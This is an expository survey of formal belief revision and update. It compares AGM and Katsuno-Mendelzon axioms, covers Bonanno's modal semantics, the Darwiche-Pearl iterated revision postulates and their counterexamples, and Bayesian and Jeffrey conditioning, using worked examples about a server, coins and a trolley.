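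Before choosing an ordering, the designer has to decide whether an input corrects a belief about an unchanged world or reports a change in the world, and neither set of axioms helps with that. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, notes that neither framework represents whether the world is static. People add that distinction when they interpret the axioms. Bonanno mentions a proposal to put times into the basic statements, so that a belief can be about the book before or after the robot's visit.

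This makes the decision explicit. Let b₁ and m₁ mean that the book and the magazine were on the floor before the visit, and b₂ and m₂ that they are there afterwards. The person believes that exactly one of b₁ and m₁ is true. If they also believe that nothing moved, adding b₂ implies b₁, so m₁ and m₂ must both be false. If they believe only that the magazine stayed where it was, adding b₂ leaves m₂ open. In both cases the person only adds b₂ to their existing beliefs. But an agent that works this way needs beliefs about what moved, and its designer has to supply rules for those beliefs.

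### Translating the axioms into modal logic

Bonanno compares the two theories by translating both into one modal logic, a logic with operators for notions such as belief and necessity. *A modal logic translation of the AGM axioms for belief revision* (Bonanno, 2025) uses three operators. Bα means the agent believes α, α > β means if α is (or were) the case then β is (or would be) the case, and □α means α is necessarily true.

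The formulas get their meaning from a structure called a Kripke-Lewis frame, which has three parts:

- a set of states;
- a belief relation, which gives for each state s the non-empty set D(s) of states that the agent considers possible when it is in s;
- a selection function f, which takes a state s and a non-empty set of states E and returns f(s, E), the members of E closest to s.

A model adds a list of the basic statements true in each state. The notation [α] means the set of states where α is true. The formula Bα is true at s if α is true in every state in D(s), and □α is true if α is true in every state. The conditional α > β is true at s if β is true in every state in f(s, [α]), or if α is true in no state.

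In belief revision, the statement that β belongs to K ∗ α translates to B(α > β), so the revised belief set contains exactly those statements β for which the agent believes "if α then β" before the revision. The agent believes this conditional when, for each state it considers possible, β is true in all the closest states where α is true. Bonanno uses the same translation for update.

This resembles the Ramsey test, but Gärdenfors's impossibility proof does not apply, because K contains only statements without modal operators. B(α > β) is a statement about the agent and is not in K.

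His own example has the same logical form as the book and the magazine. An agent outside two rooms, A and B, believes that the lights are either on in both or off in both. Of the four states, "both on", "both off", "only A on" and "only B on", it therefore considers only the first two possible. In one scenario, nobody has entered, and a camera image shows that the light in room B is on. In the other, the agent watches a robot enter room B, where a motion sensor switches the light on if it was off.

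In each scenario, the closest state to "both on" where B's light is on is "both on" itself. Revision and update differ here only in the selection function's value for "both off". For the camera image, that value is "both on", so the agent believes that if B's light is on, A's is too. For the robot, it is "only B on", so the agent does not believe that conditional.

### Success, Vacuity and frame correspondence

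Each axiom becomes a modal formula, and each formula matches a condition on frames. The table gives three of them. The conditions apply to every state s and every non-empty set of states E, and t stands for any state in D(s).

| Axiom | Modal formula | Condition on frames |
|---|---|---|
| Success | B(α > α) | f(t, E) ⊆ E |
| Vacuity | (¬B¬α ∧ B(α → β)) → B(α > β) | If D(s) and E overlap, f(t, E) ⊆ D(s) ∩ E |
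| K⋄2 | Bα → (Bβ ↔ B(α > β)) | If D(s) ⊆ E, the sets f(t, E) together make up exactly D(s) |

Success now means that the agent believes "if α then α", which is hard to dispute. Vacuity requires an agent to believe "if α then β" (α > β) when it does not believe ¬α and does believe α → β. The arrow is the ordinary logical one, so α → β is true whenever α is false or β is true, whereas the truth of α > β depends on which states are closest. Vacuity therefore links a belief about the states the agent considers possible to a belief about where the input would lead.

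Its frame condition requires the agent to look for the closest α-states among those it already considers possible, if there are any. In the camera scenario, "both off" must therefore lead to "both on", not "only B on". Bonanno compares this to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's principle that anyone evaluating a conditional such as "if the book is on the floor, the magazine isn't" should stay, if possible, within the worlds that the conversation has left open.

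An axiom corresponds to a frame condition when it holds in every model built on a frame that meets the condition and, for any frame that fails the condition, some assignment of truth values to the basic statements makes the axiom false.

For Success, the first half holds because α is true in all the selected states if they always lie in [α]. For the second half, take a frame where f(t, E) contains a state outside E, for some t that the agent considers possible at s. Let p be a basic statement true exactly in E. Then p is false in one of the states selected for p, so at s the agent does not believe "if p then p".

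The argument for Vacuity is similar. Suppose D(s) and E overlap, but f(t, E) contains a state outside D(s) ∩ E. Let p be true exactly in E, and q exactly in D(s) ∩ E. The agent does not believe ¬p, and it believes p → q, since every p-state it considers possible is a q-state. But q is false in one of the selected states, so the agent does not believe "if p then q".

Correspondence identifies exactly which frames obey an axiom, but it does not select one of them. In the example with the lights, the full set of AGM conditions determines what the agent believes after any input that is true in "both on" or "both off". If the agent instead learns that exactly one light is on, it may conclude that only A is on, that only B is on, or that it cannot tell which, because it had ruled out both of the states where exactly one is on. These three conclusions correspond to the three revision rules that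 AGM allows for a belief set with two worlds to rank.

The selection function contains more detail than the revision rule, because different selection functions can give the same revised beliefs. For example, the agent will be unable to tell which light is on if "both on" leads to "only A on" and "both off" leads to "only B on", or the reverse, or if either starting state leads to both outcomes. Seven combinations of selections give this result. A designer who accepts every axiom in its modal form still has to choose the selection function.

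### How far AGM is a special case of KM

Because both sets of axioms are now in one language, we can check whether one implies the other. Bonanno proves that every axiom of his modal logic for KM is a theorem of his logic for AGM. The two logics share most of their axioms, so he only has to derive the translations of K⋄2, K⋄6 and K⋄7.

The derivation of K⋄2 shows how this works. Suppose the agent believes α. Its beliefs are consistent, so it does not believe ¬α. If it also believes β, then it believes α → β, so by Vacuity it believes "if α then β". Conversely, if it believes "if α then β", then by Inclusion it believes α → β, and since it believes α, it believes β.

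His version of K⋄7, (K ⋄ α) ∩ (K ⋄ β) ⊆ K ⋄ (α ∨ β), is weaker than Katsuno and Mendelzon's original and already follows from K⋄0, K⋄1, K⋄4 and K⋄5. The original does not follow from those axioms, but AGM rules satisfy it too, so the containment holds with either version.

Pavlos Peppas and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 1996 using orderings. They proved that for any one belief set and any AGM rule, some update rule gives the same results. In the book and magazine case, if "book only" is the closest book-world to "magazine only", update reproduces the conclusion that the magazine is not on the floor.

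This works only for one belief set at a time. Suppose another person believes the magazine is on the floor and has no view on the book, so that "magazine only" and "both" are possible. If they learn that the book is on the floor, Vacuity requires them to conclude "both". An update rule that agreed with AGM here would have to move "magazine only" to "both", but for the first person it had to move "magazine only" to "book only". K⋄8 gives each world one ordering, whatever else the agent considers possible, so no KM rule can agree with AGM for both people.

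Bonanno leaves K⋄8 out of the comparison because he considers it more a condition on the interpretation than an axiom. His frames allow this because two states can agree on every basic statement and still have different closest states. But K⋄8 is the axiom that makes the agent move each world separately, and it most clearly distinguishes the robot case from the colleague's report. The theorem therefore gives only limited support to his conclusion that revision and update do not differ conceptually.

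He argues that the stronger kind of update differs from AGM revision in only one axiom. In place of Vacuity, strong update has only the part of K⋄2 that lets an agent keep its beliefs when it already believed the input. The two theories would then differ only on inputs that are consistent with what the agent already believed.

That claim is correct for strong update as Bonanno defines it, where Subexpansion applies to every belief set. Katsuno and Mendelzon's K⋄9 covers only belief sets that are true in one world. Bonanno offers a proof that the general version follows from K⋄8 and K⋄9, but there are counterexamples.

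Suppose a trolley stands at one end of a corridor with five doors, and an agent believes that the trolley is at door 1 or door 5. The agent assumes that people move the trolley no further than they need to.

| The agent learns that someone has moved the trolley to | From door 1 | From door 5 | Belief after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| door 2, 3 or 4 | door 2 | door 4 | door 2 or door 4 |
| door 2 or 3 | door 2 | door 3 | door 2 or door 3 |

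Subexpansion would require the agent to conclude "door 2" from the narrower input, because door 2 is the only possibility left by the wider input that also fits the narrower one. That would be a mistake, since a trolley that started at door 5 would now be at door 3. Bonanno's proof leaves out any world whose closest α-worlds all make β false. Door 5 is such a world, because its closest α-world is door 4, but an update by "α and β" still has to move it to a world where both are true.

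The agent had disbelieved both inputs, so the two theories can also differ on surprising news. Bonanno's 2024 paper had listed two differences, in Vacuity and Subexpansion, and that account is more accurate for Katsuno and Mendelzon's own version of strong update.

### Supposing and learning

In the modal translation, K ∗ α represents a set of conditionals that the agent believes before any input arrives. Bonanno takes this to support Levi's view that AGM describes how people reason when they suppose something for the sake of argument, not how they change their beliefs when they learn something.

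On Levi's account, supposing differs from learning because a supposition needs no explanation. Someone who supposes α can keep their other beliefs as far as possible, without asking how α came to be true. But someone who believed α was false and then learns from a reliable source that it is true has to ask why they were wrong, and the answer may undermine other beliefs. Bonanno cites some experimental evidence that people treat the two differently. In a 2012 study by Jiaying Zhao and colleagues, supposing that one event had happened changed people's probability estimates for another event less than learning that the first had happened.

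Some of Bonanno's examples are compatible with AGM. In one from *Supposing versus learning*, the narrator's friend Bob has viewed three houses and made an offer on one. The narrator thinks Bob cares most about a short commute, and so believes he chose house A, the closest to his work. Supposing that it was not A, the narrator picks B, the next closest. On learning that it was not A, the narrator might decide that Bob cares about size after all and pick C. The input contradicts the narrator's beliefs in both cases, and AGM's axioms allow either response. The example shows only that one person may need different orderings for supposing and learning.

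The shellfish example is a more serious challenge. In *Supposing and learning*, Bonanno (2026) imagines that a neighbour gives a shrimp-and-lobster party. The narrator knows that their friend Steve went, and believes, though not strongly, that Steve is allergic to shellfish. The narrator has no view on whether Steve ate, but believes that if he did, he got sick.

If the narrator supposes that Steve ate, the narrator concludes that Steve got sick. AGM requires this conclusion because the supposition is compatible with the narrator's beliefs. But a narrator who learns that Steve actually ate may well doubt the allergy and no longer expect Steve to have been sick. That response violates Vacuity, and no choice of ordering can produce it.

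In a variant, the narrator does not know whether Steve went. Supposing that he went, they believe that if he ate he got sick, so Subexpansion requires them to expect sickness on the input "Steve went and ate". But someone who learned that he had done both might again give up the belief in the allergy. Bonanno concludes that learning needs different axioms. He writes K ⊙ α for what the agent believes after learning α.

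| AGM axiom | Bonanno's treatment for learning |
|---|---|
| Closure, Success, Consistency, Extensionality | He keeps them. |
| Inclusion and Vacuity | He replaces them with two weaker conditions. If the agent already believed α, nothing changes. If it did not believe ¬α, and β follows from its beliefs together with α, then it does not come to believe ¬β. |
| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | He drops them. |
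| (no AGM counterpart on the list) | He adds that whatever the agent would believe after learning α, and also after learning β, it believes after learning "α or β". |

To model this, he adds a second selection function that takes the agent's present state and an input and returns a new state with its own set D of possible states. When the agent supposes something, it stays in its present state and consults conditionals it already believes, but when it learns something, it moves to a new state whose beliefs may differ in ways those conditionals did not indicate.

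When an input is compatible with an agent's beliefs, the AGM axioms only let the agent rule worlds out. Bonanno's weakened axioms require the agent to keep at least one world it considered possible where the input is true, but let it add worlds it had ruled out. In the party case, the narrator's only belief about eating and sickness was that eating would lead to sickness. When the narrator learns that Steve ate, AGM leaves only the possibility that Steve ate and got sick. Bonanno's axioms also allow the narrator to consider it possible that Steve ate and was fine.

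The learning axioms therefore don't determine a single result when the input is compatible with the agent's beliefs, whereas AGM does. Even then, someone has to decide which other beliefs the input casts doubt on.

The replacement for Vacuity also conflicts with one of Bonanno's remarks, so either the axiom is still too strong or the remark is mistaken. Bonanno says that, on learning that Steve ate, the narrator might go further and conclude that Steve did not get sick. The new axiom rules out that conclusion, because the narrator had no view on whether Steve ate and believed that eating would have made him sick.

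### Whether a richer input would save Vacuity

A defender of AGM could reply that the narrator learned more than "Steve ate". Perhaps the real input was that someone saw Steve eating, which might justify a different change.

Merely adding detail does not help. If the narrator had no view on whether anyone would see Steve eating, this input is also compatible with their beliefs, and Vacuity again requires them to keep the belief in the allergy. The same is true of "a reliable person has told me that Steve ate", as long as the narrator had not ruled out hearing this.

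A richer input can save the axiom if it contradicts the narrator's beliefs. "Steve was seen eating and was perfectly well the next day" conflicts with the belief that eating would have made him sick. "Steve knowingly helped himself to the shrimp" conflicts with the allergy if the narrator believes that people with allergies never knowingly eat what harms them. In either case Vacuity no longer applies, and AGM permits the narrator to give up the belief in the allergy, or to keep it and give up something else, depending on the ordering.

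Another possible defence is that the narrator never fully believed in the allergy, since Bonanno says the belief was not strong. Worlds where Steve has no allergy were then possible from the start, so adding "Steve ate" does not imply that he was sick. But supposing that he ate no longer implies it either, and the example loses its contrast between supposing and learning.

Whether this defence is fair depends on what counts as believing something. Suppose the narrator believes a statement when its probability is at least 80 percent. They give Steve's allergy a probability of 80 percent, and think there is a 10 percent chance that he would eat if allergic and a 90 percent chance if not. The probability that he ate is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26 percent, so the narrator believes neither that he ate nor that he didn't. When they learn that he ate, the probability of the allergy falls to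 0.08/0.26, or about 31 percent. The narrator has followed the rules of probability and still drops a belief that the input did not contradict. On this understanding of belief, Bonanno's objection holds and the response he describes is reasonable.

The objection is weaker if believing something means treating it as settled, because a narrator who was certain of the allergy would have no reason to doubt it on hearing that Steve ate. But people treat few things as settled, and an agent with only settled beliefs would have little to revise.

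The appeal to richer inputs also creates a problem for AGM's defenders. Real news nearly always comes with details about who reported it, when, and how they knew. If defenders may add enough of this detail to produce a contradiction, they can explain away any apparent violation of Vacuity. The axiom would then apply only to bare statements such as "Steve ate", which is how people usually state a supposition.

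## Repeated revision and the Darwiche–Pearl axioms

Suppose the technician tells the assistant that the server is down, and later that the backup is out of date. AGM gives the assistant a new belief set after the first message, but not the new plausibility ordering it needs to revise its beliefs after the second.

### What AGM requires of a second input

Write K ∗ α ∗ β for the agent's beliefs after it revises by α and then by β. AGM does settle one case. Freund and Lehmann show that if β is compatible with K ∗ α, the result is the same as revising once by "α and β". But if β contradicts K ∗ α, the axioms place no further constraint on how the agent responds, as Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) point out in *When is an example a counterexample?*

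The assistant initially believes p (the server is up) and q (the backup is current). Suppose it keeps q when it hears ¬p. The next message, ¬q, contradicts its beliefs, so it has to drop q. AGM then allows it to keep believing that the server is down, hold no view on the server, or go back to believing that the server is up, although nobody has told it so.

### The four axioms

Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* that AGM is too weak to preserve an agent's conditional beliefs (its beliefs about what would hold if some input were true). They proposed four more axioms. For rules that satisfy AGM, each axiom is equivalent to a condition on how the ordering changes when the agent revises by α.

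| Axiom | In symbols | Condition on the new ordering |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If β implies α, K ∗ α ∗ β = K ∗ β | Worlds where α is true keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If β implies ¬α, K ∗ α ∗ β = K ∗ β | Worlds where α is false keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If α ∈ K ∗ β, then α ∈ K ∗ α ∗ β | An α-world that ranked above a ¬α-world still does. |
| C4 | If ¬α ∉ K ∗ β, then ¬α ∉ K ∗ α ∗ β | An α-world that ranked at least as high as a ¬α-world still does. |

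C1 covers a later message that is more specific than the earlier one, and C2 covers a later message that contradicts it. In both cases the agent ends up with the beliefs it would have had if only the later message had arrived. C3 and C4 prevent news of α from making α-worlds less plausible relative to other worlds.

Darwiche and Pearl first stated these axioms for belief sets, and Freund and Lehmann proved that in this form C2 contradicts AGM. Their proof uses a self-contradictory input, but consistent inputs also produce the contradiction. Suppose one assistant believes only q and another believes only p. Both learn "p and q" and now have the same belief set. Both then learn that exactly one of the two statements is true. By C2, each must respond as if this were the only message it received. The first must therefore conclude that only q is true, and the second that only p is true. No function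 of their shared belief set and the new message can give both answers.

Darwiche and Pearl responded by making revision a function of a belief state. They required only that each state have an associated belief set and otherwise left the notion of a state open (Guan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023, *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update*). The state can therefore include the plausibility ordering.

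The four axioms narrow the choice of a new ordering but still leave several options. Suppose the assistant ranks "both true" first, then "q alone true", "p alone true" and "neither true", because it thinks that a server failure is more likely than a stale backup and that both faults together are least likely. When it learns ¬p, AGM requires "q alone true" to move to the top but allows any of thirteen orders for the other three worlds. C1 to C4 leave five, which differ only in where they put "neither true". That world can rank above "both true", level with it, between "both true" and "p alone true", level with "p alone true", or last.

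These axioms do not carry over to a changing world. Guan and colleagues prove that the counterparts of C1 and C2 for update each contradict the KM axioms. The trolley in the corridor shows why C2 fails. If someone moves it from door 1 to door 5, and then to door 2, 3 or 4, the shortest second move leaves it at door 4. C2 would put it at door 2 because it ignores the first move.

### Three rules and two messages

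Craig Boutilier's natural revision moves the most plausible α-worlds to the top and leaves the rest of the ordering unchanged. Abhaya Nayak's lexicographic revision ranks every α-world above every ¬α-world and keeps the old order within each group. Booth and Meyer (2011) introduced restrained revision in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*. It moves the most plausible α-worlds to the top, keeps every strict ranking among the remaining worlds, and breaks ties between α-worlds and ¬α-worlds in favour of the α-worlds. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) describes it as first breaking the ties and then applying natural revision.

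The table shows what happens when the assistant learns ¬p and then ¬q, starting from either the strict order above or a second order in which "p alone true" and "neither true" tie for last place.

| Starting order | Rule | Order after ¬p | Belief about p after ¬q |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | natural | q alone, both, p alone, neither | p |
| strict | restrained | q alone, both, p alone, neither | p |
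| strict | lexicographic | q alone, neither, both, p alone | ¬p |
| last two tied | natural | q alone, both, then p alone and neither tied | no view |
| last two tied | restrained | q alone, both, neither, p alone | ¬p |
| last two tied | lexicographic | q alone, neither, both, p alone | ¬p |

With the strict order, natural and restrained revision make the assistant return to believing that the server is up. The only ¬q-worlds are "p alone true" and "neither true", and the first message did not change their order. If the two messages had arrived in the opposite order, the assistant would have believed that the server was down and the backup was current. Under these two rules, the assistant accepts the last message and gives up the first, whereas lexicographic revision leads to "neither true" in either order.

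Each of the three rules determines exactly one new ordering from the old ordering and the input, but the starting ordering is still a free choice. An assistant that believes p and q can start with any of thirteen orderings. Under natural revision, nine of them lead it to keep ¬p after the two messages, three lead it back to p, and one leaves it with no view on p. Under restrained revision, ten lead it to keep ¬p and three lead it back to p. Lexicographic revision gives ¬p from all thirteen, but the starting ordering still determines what the assistant believes about the backup between the two messages.

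### The axiom behind each rule

Under all three rules, K ∗ α ∗ β equals either K ∗ (α ∧ β), meaning the agent combines the inputs, or K ∗ β, meaning it responds as if it had received only the later one. The rules differ in when they combine the inputs. The table assumes that α and β are each consistent.

| Rule | Combines the inputs when | Axiom that singles it out |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | β is compatible with K ∗ α | If ¬β ∈ K ∗ α, then K ∗ α ∗ β = K ∗ β. |
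| Restrained | β is compatible with K ∗ α, or α is compatible with K ∗ β | Independence: if ¬α ∉ K ∗ β, then α ∈ K ∗ α ∗ β. Also, if ¬α ∈ K ∗ β and ¬β ∈ K ∗ α, then ¬α ∈ K ∗ α ∗ β. |
| Lexicographic | α and β are compatible with each other | If α ∧ β is consistent, then α ∈ K ∗ α ∗ β. |

The axiom for natural revision is sufficient when added to AGM. The other two rules also need C1 and C2.

Natural revision makes the smallest change to the ordering that gets the agent to believe the input, which fits the idea of giving up no more than necessary. But the agent can easily lose what it has just learned. Suppose the assistant believes that the server is up. It has no view on whether payroll has run, and would still have none if it learned that the server was down. It learns that payroll has run, and then that the server is down. Under natural revision, it stops believing that payroll has run,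 because the first message didn't change the ordering among the worlds where the server is down. Booth and Meyer find Darwiche and Pearl's arguments against natural revision convincing. They call a rule admissible if it satisfies AGM, C1, C2 and Independence, which excludes natural revision.

Booth and Meyer prove that, among the admissible rules, restrained revision changes the ordering least and lexicographic revision changes it most. Restrained revision keeps the message about payroll because that message breaks a tie. But it can discard an earlier message that the later one did not contradict, as it did with the message about the server.

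Lexicographic revision never does that, but it requires the agent to trust each input a great deal. After a single report that the server is down, the assistant ranks every world where the server is down, even those it had considered absurd, as more plausible than any world where it is up. Whether this is right depends on where the reports come from. If two engineers have each inspected a different machine and reported a failure, the assistant should conclude that both machines have failed. If they are offering rival explanations of the same alarm, and the second engineer is more reliable, it makes more sense to replace the first explanation, as natural and restrained revision do, than to assume two rare faults at once.

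*Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (2019) proves that natural, restrained and lexicographic revision are the only three "elementary" rules. Roughly, a rule is elementary if it satisfies C1 to C4 and if, apart from the most plausible α-worlds, the new order of any two worlds depends only on their old order and on which of them satisfy α. C1 to C3 settle every pair except those in which an α-world started level with a ¬α-world or below it. A rule cannot move an α-world from below a ¬α-world to level with it, because two α-worlds of different rank could then tie with the same ¬α-world, which C1 forbids. Nor can it raise an α-world that started below a ¬α-world without also raising one that started level with it. The rule can therefore raise neither kind (natural revision), only the kind that started level (restrained revision), or both (lexicographic revision).

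An agent that stores more than an ordering has further options. In *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, Camargo (2026) compares six ways of revising numerical ranks, with 0 as the most plausible. One shifts all the α-worlds by the same amount so that the best has rank 0, and all the ¬α-worlds by the same amount so that the best has rank 1. Suppose the assistant uses this method and starts with "both true", "q alone true" and "p alone true" at ranks 0, 1 and 2. If "neither true" starts at rank 3, the assistant still believes ¬p after the two messages. If it starts at rank 4, the assistant has no view on p, and at rank 5 or more the assistant returns to believing p. The starting order is the same in all three cases, so the result depends on the distances between ranks. Camargo prefers a different function, which makes every ¬α-world less plausible than every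 α-world and produces the same order as lexicographic revision.

### Van Benthem's dynamic logic

The axioms so far describe a rule from outside, by relating its results to one another. Van Benthem (2007), in *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, starts from a particular rule and writes down a complete logic for it. His language has a conditional belief operator, B(γ | β), which means that γ is true in all the most plausible β-worlds. Eα means that α is true in some world, and [⇑α] means "after lexicographic revision by α". When α, β and γ describe only the world and not the agent's beliefs, the central principle is

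[⇑α]B(γ | β) ↔ (E(α ∧ β) ∧ B(γ | α ∧ β)) ∨ (¬E(α ∧ β) ∧ B(γ | β)).

This is called a reduction axiom because it turns a statement about the agent's beliefs after a revision into a statement about its beliefs before it. If some world satisfies both α and β, the best β-worlds in the new ordering are the best (α ∧ β)-worlds in the old one. Otherwise, the best β-worlds do not change.

For natural revision, [↑α], the principle is

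[↑α]B(γ | β) ↔ (¬B(¬β | α) ∧ B(γ | α ∧ β)) ∨ (B(¬β | α) ∧ B(γ | β)).

Here the agent combines α with β only if some of the most plausible α-worlds satisfy β. Van Benthem's printed formulas omit the conditions ¬E(α ∧ β) and ¬B(¬β | α), but both are necessary. Without ¬E(α ∧ β), the formula for lexicographic revision would imply that an assistant that believed p would still believe it after learning ¬p.

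With these formulas we can predict what the assistant will believe after the second message from its starting order alone. Let α be ¬p and β be ¬q. The world "neither true" satisfies both, so under lexicographic revision the assistant will believe whatever holds there, including ¬p. Under natural revision, the most plausible ¬p-world is "q alone true", which does not satisfy ¬q. The assistant will therefore believe whatever holds in the best ¬q-world of the starting order, which is "p alone true" if the order is the strict one.

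Three simpler axioms cover basic statements, negation and conjunction. Together with a complete logic of conditional belief, they let us eliminate every revision operator from a formula, one at a time. The resulting logic proves every valid statement about the rule, and a mechanical procedure can check whether a statement is valid. The reduction has to cover conditional beliefs as well as plain ones, because the agent's response to a later input depends on its conditional beliefs after the earlier one.

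Van Benthem also proves the converse. If an operation that changes the ordering satisfies the formula for [⇑α] for every α, β and γ, it must be lexicographic revision. Suppose β is true in exactly two worlds, u and v, and γ is true only in u. If α is true in u but not in v, the formula implies that u is the only best β-world after the revision, so u now ranks above v. If α is true in both worlds or in neither, the formula keeps their order the same. These cases cover every pair of worlds, so the formula determines the whole ordering.

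Weaker conditions do not determine a single rule. Success requires only that the most plausible worlds after revision satisfy the input α. Even if we also require these to be exactly the α-worlds that were most plausible before revision, the order of the remaining worlds is still open. The formula that does determine the rule specifies what happens to every conditional belief, so anyone who accepts it has already chosen lexicographic revision.

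Van Benthem is mistaken in saying that, under natural revision, receiving two mutually compatible inputs one after the other leads to the same current beliefs as receiving their conjunction. The server case is a counterexample. With the strict starting order, the single message "the server is down and the backup is out of date" leads to ¬p, but the two separate messages lead back to p. His claim is true of lexicographic revision.

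### Counterexamples to C2

The main counterexamples concern C2, which requires an agent to discard a whole message when a later one contradicts any part of it. Suppose the assistant believes that the server is up and the backup is current, and a single message tells it that the server is down and the backup is out of date. A later message says that the server is up after all. C2 requires the assistant to respond as if it had received only the later message, so it believes again that the backup is current, although nobody has withdrawn the report that the backup is out of date.

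Parikh's relevance axiom requires the opposite. After the first message the assistant's beliefs divide into ¬p and ¬q, so news about the server should not change ¬q. In *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) prove that the Darwiche–Pearl axioms are, in a strong sense, inconsistent with Parikh's axiom. A designer who wants to protect unrelated beliefs at every step therefore has to weaken one of the two.

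Stalnaker (2009), in *Iterated Belief Revision*, gives a more elaborate example. Two fair coins lie in separate boxes. Alice reports that coin 1 shows heads, and Bert independently reports that coin 2 does. Then Carla and Dora, who are both more reliable than Alice and Bert, report tails for coin 1 and coin 2 respectively. Finally Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports that coin 1 shows heads. His report has no bearing on coin 2, so it seems we should believe heads for coin 1 and tails for coin 2.

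C2 does not allow this if Carla's and Dora's reports count as one input, "both tails". Elmer's report contradicts that input, so the agent must respond as if it had never received the input. It goes back to believing that both coins show heads, as Alice and Bert reported. After Alice's and Bert's reports, the agent ranks the world "both heads" above the world "heads, then tails". Both worlds are incompatible with "both tails", so C2 requires the agent to keep them in that order.

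Pacuit and colleagues reply that the example leaves out essential information about the sources. They build a probability model whose states include the reports as well as the coins. A witness at stage t is wrong with odds of γᵗ to 1, where γ is close to zero, so later witnesses are more reliable. If the reports are independent, the relative odds of the four possibilities change as follows.

| Coins 1 and 2 | After Alice and Bert | After Carla and Dora | After Elmer |
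|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1 | γ² | γ |
| heads, tails | γ | γ | 1 |
| tails, heads | γ | γ | γ³ |
| tails, tails | γ² | 1 | γ² |

The agent ends up confident of heads for coin 1 and tails for coin 2, as Stalnaker expected. In a second version, reports made at the same stage tend to be right or wrong together. If Carla was wrong, Dora probably was too, so Elmer's report restores the belief that both coins show heads. C2 gives the right answer in that version. Pacuit and colleagues also show that if γ is infinitely small, the model yields beliefs that satisfy the AGM axioms.

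The model avoids the conflict with C2 because its inputs are reports. "Carla said tails" and "Elmer said heads" can both be true even though their claims contradict each other, so C2 does not apply.

A less drastic repair is to enter the five reports one at a time, starting with all four possibilities equally plausible. Lexicographic revision, which satisfies C2, then gives the answer Stalnaker wanted. Natural revision instead ends with the belief that both coins show heads. Restrained revision reaches the right final answer, but it wrongly drops Carla's report about coin 1 when Dora reports on coin 2. The example therefore counts against C2 only if the two reports form a single input, and Stalnaker observes that the theory does not define a single input.

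This defence has the same weakness as the appeal to richer inputs in the dispute over Vacuity, since added detail could explain away any counterexample. To address this, Pacuit and colleagues suggest a test based on a condition called "coarsening at random". When it holds, an agent that ignores how its information arrived reaches the same conclusions as one that models this explicitly. If an apparent counterexample arises because the condition fails, they say the theory was misapplied, but they would blame the theory itself if the problem remained in a model that someone had independent reasons to adopt. They also concede that their probability model may not satisfy people who want a theory of changing orderings, since it fixes every possible response in advance.

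Stalnaker concludes that we can say little of substance about repeated revision without an explicit account of the agent's information about its sources. The coin example supports him. The same five reports justify different beliefs about coin 2 depending on whether Carla's and Dora's errors are linked, and an ordering of the four coin worlds cannot represent that link.

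## Bayes' rule, where the axioms do fix the change

A plausibility ordering only ranks worlds, while a probability distribution also measures how much more likely one world is than another. For an agent whose state is a distribution, two axioms determine the whole new state after many kinds of input. The new state is also a distribution, so the agent can handle the next input in the same way.

### Two rules and a worked example

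Bayes' rule covers an input E that the agent learns with certainty. If E had a probability above zero, the new probability of any statement A is its old probability given E:

P′(A) = P(A | E) = P(A ∧ E) / P(E).

Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, covers less certain news. The input assigns new probabilities π₁, …, πₙ to statements E₁, …, Eₙ, exactly one of which must be true. Statements of this kind form a partition. The agent adopts the new probabilities and leaves everything conditional on each Eᵢ as it was:

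P′(A) = π₁P(A | E₁) + … + πₙP(A | Eₙ).

Bayes' rule is the special case in which one πᵢ is 1.

Suppose the assistant gives the four server worlds the probabilities in the first column below. It then either learns for certain that the server is down or gets a garbled message that lowers the probability of p from 0.7 to 0.3.

| World | Start | After learning ¬p | After shifting p to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
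| both true | 0.4 | 0 | 0.171 |
| p alone true | 0.3 | 0 | 0.129 |
| q alone true | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.467 |
| neither true | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| Probability of q | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.638 |

The probability of q is 0.4/0.7 = 4/7 if the server is up and 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 if it is down. Bayes' rule gives 2/3. Jeffrey's rule gives a weighted average of the two, 0.3 × 4/7 + 0.7 × 2/3 ≈ 0.638.

### Responsiveness and conservativeness

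*Belief revision generalized* (Dietrich, List and Bradley, 2015) derives both rules from the same two axioms. It represents an input as the set I of all distributions compatible with what the agent has learned. "The server is down" is the set of distributions that give p probability 0, and the garbled message is the set of those that give p probability 0.3. P_I is the agent's distribution after the input.

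- Responsiveness: P_I belongs to I.
- Conservativeness: if I is strongly silent on the probability of A given B, then P_I(A | B) = P(A | B), provided that B has a probability above zero before and after.

Strong silence is defined when A is true in some but not all of the B-worlds, and each B-world has positive probability in at least one distribution in I. The input is strongly silent if two conditions hold. First, I contains at least one distribution that gives positive probability to both "A and B" and "B but not A". Second, changing the probability of A given B in any such distribution to any value from 0 to 1 always produces a distribution in I, provided the probability of B and all probabilities conditional on "A and B", on "B but not A" and on ¬B stay the same.

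The garbled message is strongly silent on the probability of q given p, because moving probability between "both true" and "p alone true" leaves the probability of p at 0.3. The same is true of q given ¬p. Conservativeness therefore keeps these two conditional probabilities at 4/7 and 2/3, and Responsiveness sets the probability of p to 0.3. These three numbers determine the probability of every world.

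The same argument works for any partition, because P_I(A) is always the sum of P_I(A | Eᵢ) × P_I(Eᵢ). Conservativeness fixes the first factor in each term and Responsiveness fixes the second, which gives Jeffrey's formula. To prove the converse, that Jeffrey's rule satisfies Conservativeness, Dietrich and colleagues had to find every conditional probability on which a Jeffrey input is strongly silent. They show that these are exactly the ones whose condition B lies inside a single member of the partition, and Jeffrey's rule leaves all of them unchanged.

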